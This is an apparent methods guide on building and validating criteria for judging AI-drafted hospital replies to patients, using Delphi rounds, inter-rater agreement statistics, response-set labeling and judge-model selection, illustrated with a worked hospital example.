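A Swiss team used the technique to begin a scoring tool for medical teams treating a simulated war casualty (Weber, Teuber and colleagues, 2026, *A novel evaluation tool for combat trauma simulation*). At a meeting, five experts wrote items alone, presented them in turn, combined them and voted. The panel then grew to 14, half civilian and half military, and revised the draft through five rounds of anonymous questionnaires. The final tool has 35 items.

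Weber and colleagues limited the meeting to five people for logistical reasons, and admit that this may have limited what the other nine panel members could contribute. The five were physicians or had equivalent experience, whereas six members of the full panel were not physicians. Everyone could propose changes later, but by then most of the panel was editing a list that others had written. A hospital that invited only some of its participants to the meeting would have the same problem, particularly if it left out the patients.

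The questionnaires also produced a split much like the one over "Brief". Panel members rated each item's importance from 1 to 30. All seven civilians gave 30 to removing weapons from the casualty. The military experts gave it 19.9 on average and differed widely, perhaps because military medics sometimes leave a lightly wounded soldier armed. The mean for the whole panel was 24.9, and the item's weight in the final tool is 25. Weber and colleagues report both groups' averages in the paper, but someone scoring a team with the tool sees only the final weight.

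No one appears to have published a case in 2025 or 2026 of using the nominal group technique to write criteria for AI output. Some projects come close. In *Nurses' Perspectives on Evidence Dissemination Barriers and Large Language Model–Based Support*, 22 participants voted on the functions they wanted from a language model, such as answering questions and providing sources, but not on what would make an answer good. *Chatbot-based health interventions in low- and middle-income countries* describes a modified nominal group that worked on improving a parenting chatbot.

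The most similar recent project on criteria used a different procedure. In *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, Yeh, Shih and colleagues (2026) started from a draft by a group at a Taiwanese hospital, collected comments from 58 panelists, and held a single vote among 42 of them. No patients took part, because the criteria were for judging advice to clinicians. The panel kept 21 of 24 detailed criteria. One of the three it dropped was whether the AI's answer plans the next steps, which 29 of the 42 voters called necessary when 30 were required.

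## Collecting criteria by anonymous rounds: the Delphi method

A meeting needs all twelve participants in one room, where a senior doctor's opinion may sway the others. The *Delphi method* replaces the meeting with repeated anonymous questionnaires. After each round, a coordinator shows participants how the group answered and lets them change their own answers. Most organizers use the method to reach agreement, but one version, the *policy Delphi*, is meant to bring out opposing views and the reasons for them.

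### How the rounds work

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) traces the method to Dalkey's work with Olaf Helmer in 1953 at RAND, an American research institute, and lists three features. Participants answer anonymously, which weakens the influence of dominant people. They answer the same questions more than once, and see a summary of the previous round before answering again. The coordinator then combines the final answers into a statistic such as the median, though opinions may still differ widely at that point.

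At the hospital, the first questionnaire would contain the open question about what makes a reply good or bad. The coordinator would turn the answers into a list of criteria, taking the same care over near-duplicates as in a meeting. In the second round, participants would rate the importance of each criterion from 1 to 9 and could add comments. In the third, they would see the comments, their own earlier ratings and a chart of everyone's ratings, then rate the criteria again. The process can be slow. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* (McCabe, O'Donald and colleagues, 2026) gave a panel of psychologists three weeks for the second round and five for the third.

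Organizers also need a stopping rule. They can stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the answers stop changing much, or when agreement reaches a *consensus threshold*, the share of agreement they count as consensus.

Dalkey and Helmer wanted "the most reliable consensus of opinion of a group of experts" (quoted in Niederberger and Spranger, 2020, *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*). That aim makes most sense for questions with a right answer. Dalkey tested the method by asking students for figures such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965, but nobody can look up the right length for a reply to a patient. Dalkey also mentions some evidence that people expressing personal values change their answers very little after feedback, so extra rounds may not bring the hospital's patients and doctors closer to agreement.

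### When twelve ratings count as agreement

Suppose that in the second round the patients rate the importance of "brief" at 8, 8, 9 and 9, the nurses at 7, 7, 8 and 8, and the doctors at 2, 2, 3 and 3. The median is 7.5. If the hospital keeps every criterion with a median of 7 or more, "brief" goes into the rubric. But only eight of the twelve participants, or 67 percent, rate it 7 or higher. If the hospital instead requires 70 percent of participants to rate a criterion 7 or higher, it leaves "brief" out.

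Organizers use both kinds of rule. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools in Medical Research (GAMER)*, a plan for writing reporting guidelines, accepts an item with a median of 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, unless someone has made a substantial comment about its content. Percentages are much more common. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 studies published between 2018 and 2021 and found that 81 percent defined consensus as percentage agreement. The cut-off was usually 70, 75 or 80 percent, but ranged from 40 to 100.

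Other definitions of agreement give different results. Linstone and Turoff's handbook *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications* (1975) mentions a rule that limits the spread of the middle half of the ratings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi with 272 experts, uses a stricter rule for some questions, requiring at least 90 percent of ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60 percent to equal it. *From Evaluation to Implementation*, a study of how hospitals adopt surgical robots, measures agreement within each stakeholder group. At least 70 percent of a group must place an item in the same category: low (1 to 3), moderate (4 to 6) or high (7 to 9).

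| Rule | Result for "brief" | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|
| The median is at least 7 | 7.5 | Yes |
| At least 70 percent rate it 7 or higher | 67 percent | No |
| The middle half of the ratings spans at most 2 points | 5 points | No |
| At least 90 percent are within a point of the median, and over 60 percent are on it | 50 percent and 0 percent | No |
| At least 70 percent of each group choose the same category | 100 percent in each group | Yes, within each group |

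The last rule is the most informative for the hospital. All the patients and nurses consider brevity highly important and all the doctors consider it unimportant, so each group agrees internally, but the doctors disagree with the other two. The robot study did not use means or medians as its main test because they can mask disagreement. But it recorded only one answer per department after a discussion, which left out any minority view that remained within the department.

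A percentage also depends on how many people from each group take part. If the hospital had invited six patients instead of four, and the extra two had also rated "brief" 8 or 9, the result would have been 10 out of 14, or 71 percent. If instead one doctor had dropped out, it would have been 8 out of 11, or 73 percent. Either change would put "brief" over a 70 percent threshold without anyone changing their rating. Dropping out is common enough to matter, since the median panel in the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed had 31 people in the first round and 26 in the last.

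The length of the scale also affects how much consensus a study finds. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment by Lange and colleagues that compared scales of three, five and nine points with the same 75 percent cut-off. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, partly because the researchers counted different numbers of scale points as agreement. The hospital should choose its scale and threshold before it sees any ratings, so that whoever analyzes the results can't pick a rule that gives the answer they prefer.

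### The policy Delphi

A doctor's rating of 2 for "brief" could mean either indifference or opposition, as could a score of zero in the meeting's vote. A policy Delphi has separate questions for the two.

Murray Turoff introduced the method in 1969 and explains it in a chapter of the handbook. In his view, a policy question has informed advocates and referees but no experts, so the organizers should look for the "strongest possible opposing views" and leave the decision to someone else. Ten to fifty people might take part, and a small committee then uses the results to write the policy. At the hospital, that role would go to whoever already has the final say over the rubric.

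Turoff divides the work into six phases. For the hospital they might look like this:

1. The organizers state the issue, such as how long a reply about a possible side effect should be.
2. They and the participants list the options. These might include a 120-word limit, no limit, or a short reply with a fuller explanation that the patient can open.
3. Participants give their first positions, which show the organizers where people disagree.
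4. Participants give the reasons, facts and assumptions behind their positions.
5. Everyone rates those reasons, including the ones offered by the other side.
6. Everyone rates the options again.

In principle this takes five rounds. Most organizers use three or four, by listing the obvious options themselves and asking for positions and reasons in the first questionnaire, but then options from participants arrive later and get less attention. If a patient suggests the reply with a fuller explanation, for example, the others have fewer chances to criticize or improve it.

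Participants use four rating scales, two for the options and two for the reasons:

| Scale | What people rate | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Desirability | Options | Very desirable, desirable, undesirable, very undesirable |
| Feasibility | Options | Definitely feasible, possibly feasible, possibly unfeasible, definitely unfeasible |
| Importance | Reasons | Very important, important, slightly important, unimportant |
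| Confidence | Reasons | Certain, reliable, risky, unreliable |

A doctor who thinks a 120-word limit would harm patients can now rate it very undesirable. Participants rate feasibility separately because people often want things that won't work, or reject things that would. For example, everyone might want a fuller explanation behind a link, but it would be unfeasible if the hospital's messaging system couldn't display it. Turoff expects such items to cause the most discussion and sometimes to lead to new options.

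None of the scales has a neutral point, so participants must either take a side or answer "no judgment". Turoff argues that neutral answers add little to a debate and that people should think until they can take a position. This makes sense for people who are undecided because they haven't thought about the question. It works less well for a nurse who has thought about length and considers 100 and 200 words equally good. She must either invent a preference or abstain. Before the hospital leaves abstainers out of its percentages, it should read their comments.

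### Missing information or different interests

Turoff wants the organizers to find out whether people who disagree about an option lack information about its consequences or have different interests. The ratings of the reasons can help show which. Suppose the doctors defend full replies by writing that "patients who get short replies miss warning signs". If the patients rate this reason very important but unreliable, they disagree with the doctors about a fact. The hospital could give each draft to some patients and test which symptoms they remember. If the patients rate the reason reliable and still want short replies, perhaps because they find long messages exhausting when they are ill, the test would do little to resolve the disagreement.

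The distinction won't always be this clear. Turoff warns that people may not know what motivates their views, so a doctor worried about being blamed for an omission might sincerely describe the worry as concern for patients. A person can also have both kinds of reason.

Turoff recommends four or more rounds when participants hold strong views. He says these people often assume at first that the other side just doesn't understand the problem and that a few comments will correct this. They realize only when the third questionnaire arrives that their opponents also think they have good arguments, and they then write more carefully. A recent policy Delphi on European AI regulation, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), had only two rounds. Its 29 experts began with the issues on which they disagreed most, but by Turoff's account they may have finished before the arguments had much effect.

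A policy Delphi can also turn agreement into disagreement, and Turoff considers this a useful result. For example, all twelve participants might initially support "concise", then discover from each other's reasons that they mean different things by it. Votes on policy items are very sensitive to wording, so if someone suggests a different wording, the organizers should add it as a new item and keep the old one.

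Turoff recommends at least two organizers, who can check each other, and a month or more to prepare the first questionnaire. The second questionnaire can be five to ten times as long as the first, because participants write so many comments. Given this work, the hospital would probably run a policy Delphi only for the few criteria its participants disagree about, and use ordinary ratings for the rest.

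### Measuring the distance between groups

To find those few criteria, the hospital could use a measure of polarization that Turoff attributes to Jerry Schneider. It takes the average rating of each group, finds the gap between every pair of groups, and adds the gaps. For "brief", the averages are 8.5 for the patients, 7.5 for the nurses and 2.5 for the doctors:

|8.5 − 7.5| + |8.5 − 2.5| + |7.5 − 2.5| = 1 + 6 + 5 = 12

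If "plain language" had averages of 8, 7.5 and 7, its total would be 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2. The totals have no fixed meaning, but the hospital can use them to rank its criteria and discuss the most divisive ones first.

With three groups, the total is twice the gap between the highest and lowest averages. The nurses could average anything from 2.5 to 8.5 and "brief" would still get 12, so the hospital has to look at the averages to see whether the nurses side with the patients or the doctors.

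The measure also misses disagreement inside the groups. If two members of every group rated a criterion 9 and the other two rated it 2, all three averages would be 5.5 and the total would be zero. Turoff notes that organizers can apply the same calculation to individuals. The gaps between all 66 pairs of the twelve people add up to 252 for this criterion and 204 for "brief", so by this measure the criterion that scored zero is more divisive. Totals for individuals rise with the number of people who vote, so the hospital should compare them only between criteria that the same number of people rated.

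### Whether people learn or conform

Suppose one doctor changes their rating of "brief" from 3 to 7 in the third round. Nine of the twelve participants (75 percent) now rate it 7 or higher, which is enough to count as consensus in many published studies. The doctor's new rating would be the same whether a nurse's comment about phone calls from confused patients persuaded them or they gave in after seeing on the chart that most people disagreed.

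Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer tested the effect of the chart alone in an experiment they report in Linstone and Turoff's handbook. Their 21 participants rated the importance of nine goals for an imaginary transport project over four rounds, mostly in class. After the first round, the researchers gave them true charts for eight goals and a false chart for the goal of keeping construction and operating costs low. The false chart made the group appear to care much less about costs than it did.

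In the second round, some people moved their ratings for costs towards the false average. The distribution of ratings for costs changed by the equivalent of about eight people out of 21, while the ratings for no other goal changed by more than six. The participants then saw the true ratings from the second round, which were less extreme than the false chart. Most of the effect disappeared in the third round, but the ratings for costs stayed slightly lower than at the start.

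The false chart came without any comments, so the participants could not have been persuaded by arguments. Someone who knows little about transport might still reasonably suspect that the others have noticed something. A patient who sees that other people don't mind long replies has less reason to suspect this, because the patient already knows what it is like to read one. The experiment tested only one false chart, on a small group working quickly, so the hospital cannot use it to estimate how large the effect would be among its own participants.

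Scheibe and colleagues also found that people whose ratings matched the most common answer tended to be less satisfied with the process. They suggest that anonymity may have encouraged some people to "capitulate, but only on paper" while keeping their original views. A hospital that mistook these matching ratings for agreement might find its doctors ignoring the rubric later. The finding is only a correlation, though, and the researchers say they can't tell what caused what.

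Later experiments have given mixed results. In one that Schifano and Niederberger summarize, participants were more likely to move their answers towards the group's when they saw that agreement was above 75 percent. In a different trial, showing each stakeholder group's answers separately increased agreement between groups, but another trial did not confirm this. People who saw their own previous answers changed them less often, but this had no clear effect on the final consensus.

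Some practitioners prefer to feed back reasons instead of statistics, so that people don't join the majority too early. The hospital could do both, first circulating the comments and letting participants revise their ratings, then showing the chart and letting them revise again. This would help separate changes prompted by the arguments from changes prompted by the numbers, but it would take an extra round.

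The hospital should also ask everyone who changes a rating to explain why in a sentence. Scheibe and colleagues asked for reasons only from people far from the group's average, which makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. A doctor who writes "I didn't know how many patients phone us because they can't find the instruction" has probably learned something. If a doctor writes "happy to go along with the others", the hospital should keep the earlier rating alongside the new one, because the doctor probably hasn't learned anything.

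### Stopping when opinions are stable

If the organizers keep running rounds until people agree, they put pressure on anyone who still disagrees. Scheibe and colleagues propose stopping when the pattern of ratings becomes stable, even if it has two separate peaks. To measure the change between rounds, the organizers count how many people chose each rating, add up the absolute differences from the previous round, and divide the total by twice the number of participants. A result below 15 percent counts as stable.

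If one doctor among the twelve participants moves from 3 to 7, the count at 3 falls by one and the count at 7 rises by one. The differences add up to two, which makes one net change, or 8 percent of the participants. Two such moves would make 17 percent, and the hospital would run another round. If nobody moves, the hospital can stop and report the result as eight people at 7 or above and four at 3 or below.

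The 15 percent limit comes from one experiment, in which about 15 percent of people changed their ratings even when they had already chosen the most common one. Scheibe and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical theory supports the limit. The calculation also ignores changes that cancel out. If a nurse moved from 7 to 3 and a doctor from 3 to 7, the calculated change would be zero, although the disagreement would no longer follow professional lines. The hospital should therefore check each group separately before it stops the rounds.

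### Reporting criteria without consensus

What happens to criteria that miss the threshold matters as much as the threshold itself. *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models* set an 80 percent threshold and left items that missed it out of the final recommendations. If the hospital did this with "brief", the rubric would contain nothing about length, and the hospital would in effect be siding with the doctors until someone objected to a long reply.

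Other recent studies treat a lack of consensus as a finding. McCabe and colleagues asked 20 British psychologists how to assess intellectual disability in adults from different cultures, and defined consensus as 85 percent agreement. Half of the 32 statements reached it, and the paper reports the other 16 as areas of divergence. However, only the seven statements with agreement between 70 and 85 percent went to the third round, so the psychologists rated at least nine of the 16 only once and could not reconsider the statements that divided them most. At 67 percent, "brief" would have been one of these. A hospital interested in disagreement should instead use its last round for the criteria furthest from consensus.

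*Enhancing Patient-Centered Health Technology Assessment* (Arcà, Barlassina and colleagues, 2026) used participants' comments to find out why they answered as they did. Twelve patients and caregivers from 12 European countries discussed how to assess a possible treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, a severe muscle-wasting disease. The first round consisted of individual interviews, and later questionnaires included open questions. The researchers say this helped them separate real disagreement from differences caused by framing or misunderstanding. Some participants, for instance, thought quality of life mattered but ranked it low because they put survival first.

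The researchers define "dissensus" as at least 80 percent of people disagreeing with a statement, which is agreement to reject it. They would label an even split a "low level of agreement". If ratings of 7 or higher counted as agreement, "brief" would get the label "high level of agreement without consensus", which doesn't show that every doctor is against it. The researchers also leave "I don't know" answers out of the percentages, so if one doctor chose that answer, the figure for "brief" would rise from 67 to 73 percent.

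*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* applies no threshold to its severity questions and reports how the experts' answers were distributed. The hospital could similarly record each criterion with each group's ratings, the main reasons on both sides, and any changes between rounds. For twelve people, the record would fit on a page or two.

### Rubrics built with the Delphi method

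Several recent projects have used Delphi rounds to write criteria for AI output. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents a rubric for summaries that language models write from medical records. Nine people took part in three rounds of a "semi-Delphi" process. Three of them were doctors who also specialized in clinical computing, and the rest were software developers, data scientists, a computational linguist and a quality improvement specialist.

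The rubric has nine attributes. The group added two of them, avoiding stigmatizing language and citing the original notes, because of concerns about AI-written summaries. Pilot testing continued until all the testers agreed on the definitions and scoring instructions. This should make scoring more consistent, but the panel included no patients, who might have recognized stigmatizing phrases that sound neutral to a doctor.

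Software can then apply such choices to many more summaries than the panel read. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, researchers had judge models score summaries on the same nine attributes, with 160 summaries for development and 40 for testing. If the panel overlooked a quality that matters to patients, even a judge model that follows the rubric perfectly will not score it.

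*Evaluating Quality of Gaming Narratives Co-created with AI* (2025) asked ten experts what makes a good AI-generated story for a video game. They sorted the qualities into the categories of the Kano model, a product design method that separates features people take for granted from features that please them when present. This could help the hospital, where everyone expects correct advice and a friendly tone may be a bonus. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine*, the panel consisted of the study's own investigators, who had to agree unanimously on the questions and reference answers. Because they shared a profession and a project, their agreement is weak evidence that patients would want the same answers.

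A rubric from a larger panel still needs testing. In *Beyond the canvas*, Aboud, AlAli and colleagues (2026) consulted 120 experts, including art professors, artists and critics, to create a rubric for identifying artistically gifted students in Saudi schools. The experts agreed on the criteria after three rounds with an 85 percent threshold, but nobody had yet used them to score students in a field trial. Two teachers who accept every criterion could still score the same drawing differently, and Aboud and colleagues list agreement between raters among the things that still need testing.

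## Having people label the same outputs independently

Participants who all want concise replies may still label the same 110-word draft differently. A patient might fail it because the main instruction comes in the last sentence, while a doctor passes it because she wouldn't cut any of it. In a meeting or questionnaire, this disagreement would come up only if someone happened to mention that draft.

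People can also disagree about criteria but agree about outputs. A patient who argued for "brief" and a doctor who argued for "complete" may both pass a 130-word reply that opens with the instruction, so they have less to settle than they would expect from their criteria. *Independent labeling*, in which several raters judge the same outputs without seeing each other's answers, can reveal both this and the opposite case, where people agree about criteria but disagree about outputs.

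There is some evidence that direct judgments contain information that scores on written criteria lose. In Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench*, attorneys judged the same AI-written legal work in two ways, by choosing the better of two outputs and by scoring each against a rubric. The researchers had generated the outputs at three intended levels of quality. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for the attorneys' choices and 0.150 for their rubric scores, where 1 is a perfect match. The hospital's drafts have no intended order, and choosing the better of two doesn't show whether either is good enough to send, so it makes sense to ask for a pass or a fail on each draft.

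### Setting up the labeling

The four patients, four nurses and four doctors each get the 20 drafts chosen earlier, along with the patient messages they reply to, in a different random order. For each draft they answer one question, such as "Should the patient get this reply as it stands?", and write a sentence explaining the answer. Nobody discusses the drafts until everyone has finished. Writing explanations slows people down, but without them the hospital would have to ask a nurse weeks later why she failed draft 14.

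Kraus and Kroll recommend a small pilot first, to see whether the instructions are causing disagreements. For example, one colleague might judge each draft as it stands while another assumes that a nurse will correct it, and clearer wording would fix that. Kraus and Kroll also recommend short tasks, because tired people make mistakes. In their study, people decided whether questions to a chatbot called for a subjective or value-based answer. Each person saw an example, tried a practice question and then labeled ten questions, plus one that tested whether they had understood the task. The researchers excluded the six people, out of 86, who failed the test question.

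The hospital's test item needs a label that nobody could reasonably dispute, as a reply addressed to the wrong patient would have. If the hospital used a contested draft, it would exclude labelers who disagree with its answer.

Each rater should label some drafts twice, a few days apart so that they are less likely to remember their first answer. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, a 2023 study of how people rate the safety of conversations, had 19 raters label some conversations in two separate phases and counted how often they disagreed with themselves. If the hospital has its twelve raters label four drafts twice, it gets 48 pairs of labels. Suppose the label changes in four of those pairs, or about 8 percent. Two people with identical views who changed their labels that often would also disagree with each other about 8 percent of the time, so a much higher rate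 between two people suggests that their views differ. Four repeats are too few to show that any one person is careless.

A judge model needs the same check, since Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that such models are also inconsistent with themselves.

### Counting the pairs who disagree

One of the short drafts answers a patient whose ankles have swollen since he started taking a new tablet. Of the twelve raters, all four patients and three of the nurses pass it, but none of the doctors do.

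*Pairwise disagreement* is the chance that two different raters, picked at random, gave different labels. Twelve people form 66 pairs. Each of the seven who passed the draft disagrees with each of the five who failed it, which makes 35 pairs:

2 × 7 × 5 / (12 × 11) = 0.53

This is close to the maximum. A six to six split would give only 0.55, because people on the same side still agree with each other.

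The hospital can make the same calculation within each group and between groups:

| | Patients | Nurses | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Nurses | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Doctors | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

The patients all agree with each other, as do the doctors, but every patient disagrees with every doctor. The nurses' figure is 0.5 even with only one dissenter, because that nurse is in three of the group's six pairs, and this is the lowest figure above zero that four people can produce.

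### Krippendorff's alpha

Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when most items are easy. Kraus and Kroll compared two AI classifiers that decided which of 7,795 questions were controversial. They agreed on 87 percent of the questions, but nearly all of that agreement was on questions that neither flagged as controversial. One flagged 87 questions and the other 1,052, with only 64 in common. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was only 0.09.

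*Krippendorff's alpha* makes a similar correction for any number of raters, and it still works when some people skip some items. It compares the disagreement within items with the disagreement that would result from mixing all the labels together and drawing pairs at random:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Three drafts are enough to show the calculation:

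| Draft | Patients who pass it | Nurses who pass it | Doctors who pass it | Total | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply about swollen ankles | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0.53 |
| Full reply to the same patient | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.53 |
| Reply that gives the wrong dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The observed disagreement is the average of the last column, 0.354. The three drafts received 12 passes and 24 fails in total, so the expected disagreement is 2 × 12 × 24 / (36 × 35) = 0.457. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.354 / 0.457, or 0.23. Kraus and Kroll got a similar figure, 0.21, from the 80 people who remained in their study.

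Calculated separately for each group, alpha is 1 for the patients, 1 for the doctors and 0.31 for the nurses. The patients all agree with each other, and so do the doctors, but the two groups pass opposite replies. The overall alpha of 0.23 doesn't show this because the formula uses only the totals for each draft. It would still be 0.23 if the seven people who passed the short reply had been two patients, two nurses and three doctors. Someone who saw only the overall figure might conclude that the raters were careless or the instructions unclear.

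Alpha also depends heavily on which drafts are in the set. Without the reply that gives the wrong dose, alpha falls to −0.02, even though no labels have changed. A team could raise alpha just by adding drafts that everyone fails.

If the hospital used three labels, such as fail, pass after editing and pass, it would need the ordinal version of alpha, which counts a disagreement between neighboring labels as smaller than one between fail and pass. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored the answers of a policy chatbot for students from 0 to 2. Ordinal alpha was 0.894 for whether the answers were grounded in the source documents and 0.687 for whether they were correct. Fleiss' kappa, another measure for several raters, was lower for both because it counts every disagreement equally, and the raters often split between 1 and 2 on correctness. *Unjamming Deferrals* treats the raters'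 consensus as a stable reference for testing a judge model. That seems generous for correctness, since all three raters agreed on only 56 percent of the answers.

### Testing whether the groups differ

*GRASP* (2023), a framework for analyzing disagreement between groups, measures how much the members of a group agree with each other and how much they agree with everyone outside it. Either figure can mislead alone. If both are high, the task may just be easy, and if both are low, everyone may find it hard. The hospital can compare them for the short reply about swollen ankles:

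| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 percent | 37.5 percent |
| Nurses | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Doctors | 100 percent | 12.5 percent |

The nurses agree with people outside their group exactly as often as with each other. Knowing that someone is a nurse therefore helps little in predicting how they will label this draft, though knowing they are a doctor helps a lot.

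With twelve people, such a pattern could be luck. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) explains that the framework checks this with permutation tests, which shuffle the group names and count how often chance alone produces a pattern at least as strong. There are 792 ways to distribute seven passes among twelve people. In 24 of them, or 3 percent, all of one group pass the draft and all of another fail it.

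That is fairly good evidence if the hospital picked this draft in advance. It is much weaker if someone looked through 20 drafts for the most striking one. If all 20 split seven to five and profession had no influence on any of them, there would still be a 46 percent chance of finding at least one such pattern, assuming the drafts were independent.

A better test uses all the drafts together. The hospital shuffles the group names among the twelve people, keeping each person's 20 labels together, then compares disagreement between groups with disagreement within them. There are 34,650 ways to assign the people to the three groups, which a computer can check quickly. Keeping each person's labels together matters because a strict rater will fail many drafts, and those fails are not separate evidence about the rater's profession.

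*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* also has raters predict how members of another group would label an item. The hospital could ask its doctors to predict the patients' labels. If the doctors expected the patients to fail the short reply, they would learn something from the patients' actual labels. If they correctly predicted that the patients would pass it but still failed it themselves, telling them what patients like would be unlikely to change their minds.

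### Forced choice and response sets

A doctor who fails the short reply may think it is dangerous, or may think pass and fail are both reasonable and lean slightly towards fail. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *forced choice* ratings, where the rater selects one option, from *response set* ratings, where the rater selects every option that could reasonably apply.

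Suppose the hospital asks again and lets people select both "pass" and "fail". The four patients and three nurses still select only "pass", and the other nurse still selects only "fail", but all four doctors select both. Eleven of the twelve people now consider a pass reasonable. When they had to choose one label, the split was seven to five, and it would have been the same if every doctor had firmly opposed a pass.

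An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, has a model of how people's views turn into the labels that researchers collect:

O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* is the share of people who would give each response set if they worked carefully. E is a table of error rates, such as the chance that someone who would normally select only "pass" selects only "fail" by mistake. F gives the chance of each forced choice for each response set, and O is the resulting share of each label. An invented group of 100 people shows the steps:

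| | Pass only | Fail only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful views | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| After six people make a mistake | 54 | 16 | 30 |
| After everyone has to choose one | 64 | 36 | Not available |

In the last step, 10 of the 30 people who accept either answer choose "pass" and 20 choose "fail". The final split is 64 "pass" to 36 "fail", so more than a third of the group appears to object to the reply, but only 10 people would reject it after careful thought.

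Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no mistakes, forced choices reveal the original response sets only if every possible set has its own option. The hospital could therefore offer a third answer, "either would be reasonable", and tell people to use it whenever they would accept both. "Not sure" would be a poor substitute because people who hadn't understood the medical question would also choose it. The problem is harder to fix on longer scales. A scale from 1 to 5 has 31 possible response sets, far too many to estimate from a handful of raters, so the researchers reduced such a scale to two options for one set of tasks with eight ratings per item.

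If the hospital already has forced-choice labels, it could ask some raters both questions about a sample of drafts and use their answers to estimate how forced choices correspond to response sets. Guerdan and colleagues did this with 200 paired answers in one experiment.

The model assumes that mistakes and forced choices follow the same pattern for every rater, regardless of group, which fits the hospital badly. Doctors who would accept either answer may tend to fail a draft because they worry about omissions, while patients in the same position pass it because they want a quick reply. A forced choice would then exaggerate the gap between the groups' views. Response sets avoid this, but a doctor who wants to avoid an argument could select both answers for every draft, and this would be noticeable only from the written reasons.

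### Choosing a judge model from people's labels

Forced choices can also lead the hospital to pick the wrong judge model. The usual way to validate a judge is to combine several people's labels into a gold label and see how often the judge matches it. Suppose the doctors and a judge model would all label a draft "could go either way" if they had that option. If the doctors choose "fail" when forced and the judge chooses "pass", the comparison counts a disagreement where there isn't one. A different judge that would label the draft "fail" even with that option would get credit for agreeing.

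Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters using public comments that people had rated for toxicity. The earlier version of their paper compared five judge models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each rater had to choose one answer, and the data combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". The researchers did not know how many of the raters who gave that combined answer would also have accepted "toxic", so they tried assumptions from none to 40 percent. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would have accepted that label, then measured how often each judge would agree with people about which comments to filter out.

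When they assumed that 30 percent of those people would have accepted "toxic", the judge chosen by the usual method matched people's decisions for 55 percent of the comments, and the judge chosen by comparing response sets matched 79 percent. When they assumed that none would have accepted it, the usual method chose a much better judge, which matched 61 percent of the decisions. The judge chosen by comparing response sets matched only 6 percent.

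The final version covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, judges chosen by the usual method performed 31 percent worse than those chosen with response sets. The human response sets came from assumptions applied to existing labels. The result is a good reason to collect response sets, but it doesn't show how much a hospital would gain by collecting them.

In the earlier version's simulations, even mistakes in 30 percent of people's answers usually affected the choice of judge less than forced choices did. Mistakes changed only the human labels, so they tended to make every judge look worse, whereas people and judges handled forced choices in different ways. Mistakes still affected estimates of how many outputs were toxic, so a hospital estimating what share of its drafts was acceptable would have to account for both mistakes and forced choices.

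### How many raters and drafts

Many datasets have only a few labels per item. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* found that raters were about evenly split between safe and unsafe on around a quarter of the conversations, and warns that three to five raters per item could easily miss this. For example, if the hospital had picked three of its twelve raters at random to label the reply about swollen ankles, there would have been a 20 percent chance that all three agreed. There was also a 36 percent chance that most of the three would have failed the reply, even though most of the twelve passed it.

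With four patients and four doctors, a single draft can be good evidence that the groups differ only if every patient disagrees with every doctor. If all the doctors and one patient had failed the short reply, a gap that large would occur by chance 14 percent of the time.

A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each group to compare the shares p₁ and p₂ who pass one draft:

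n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

| Patients who would pass the draft | Doctors who would pass it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 25 percent | 12 |
| 70 percent | 30 percent | 21 |
| 60 percent | 40 percent | 95 |

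Few hospitals could get 95 doctors to label drafts, so most can confirm only large differences. Adding drafts doesn't solve this, because if the same four doctors label 200 drafts instead of 20, the hospital will learn much more about those four but hardly anything more about their colleagues.

Published advice on sample size is mostly about comparing AI systems rather than finding out how stakeholders disagree. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations to see when a difference in how well two models agree with people becomes statistically significant. With 1,000 items and mean absolute error as the measure, it took at least 25 raters per item. Adding raters helped more than adding items for that measure, but adding items helped more for a measure that counts how often each model wins.

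These numbers rise when researchers account for each rater's habits across items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for DICES, a set of conversations rated for safety, and from 9 to 20 for a set of toxicity ratings. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for ranking translation systems. Rankings were more stable when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were each rated twice.

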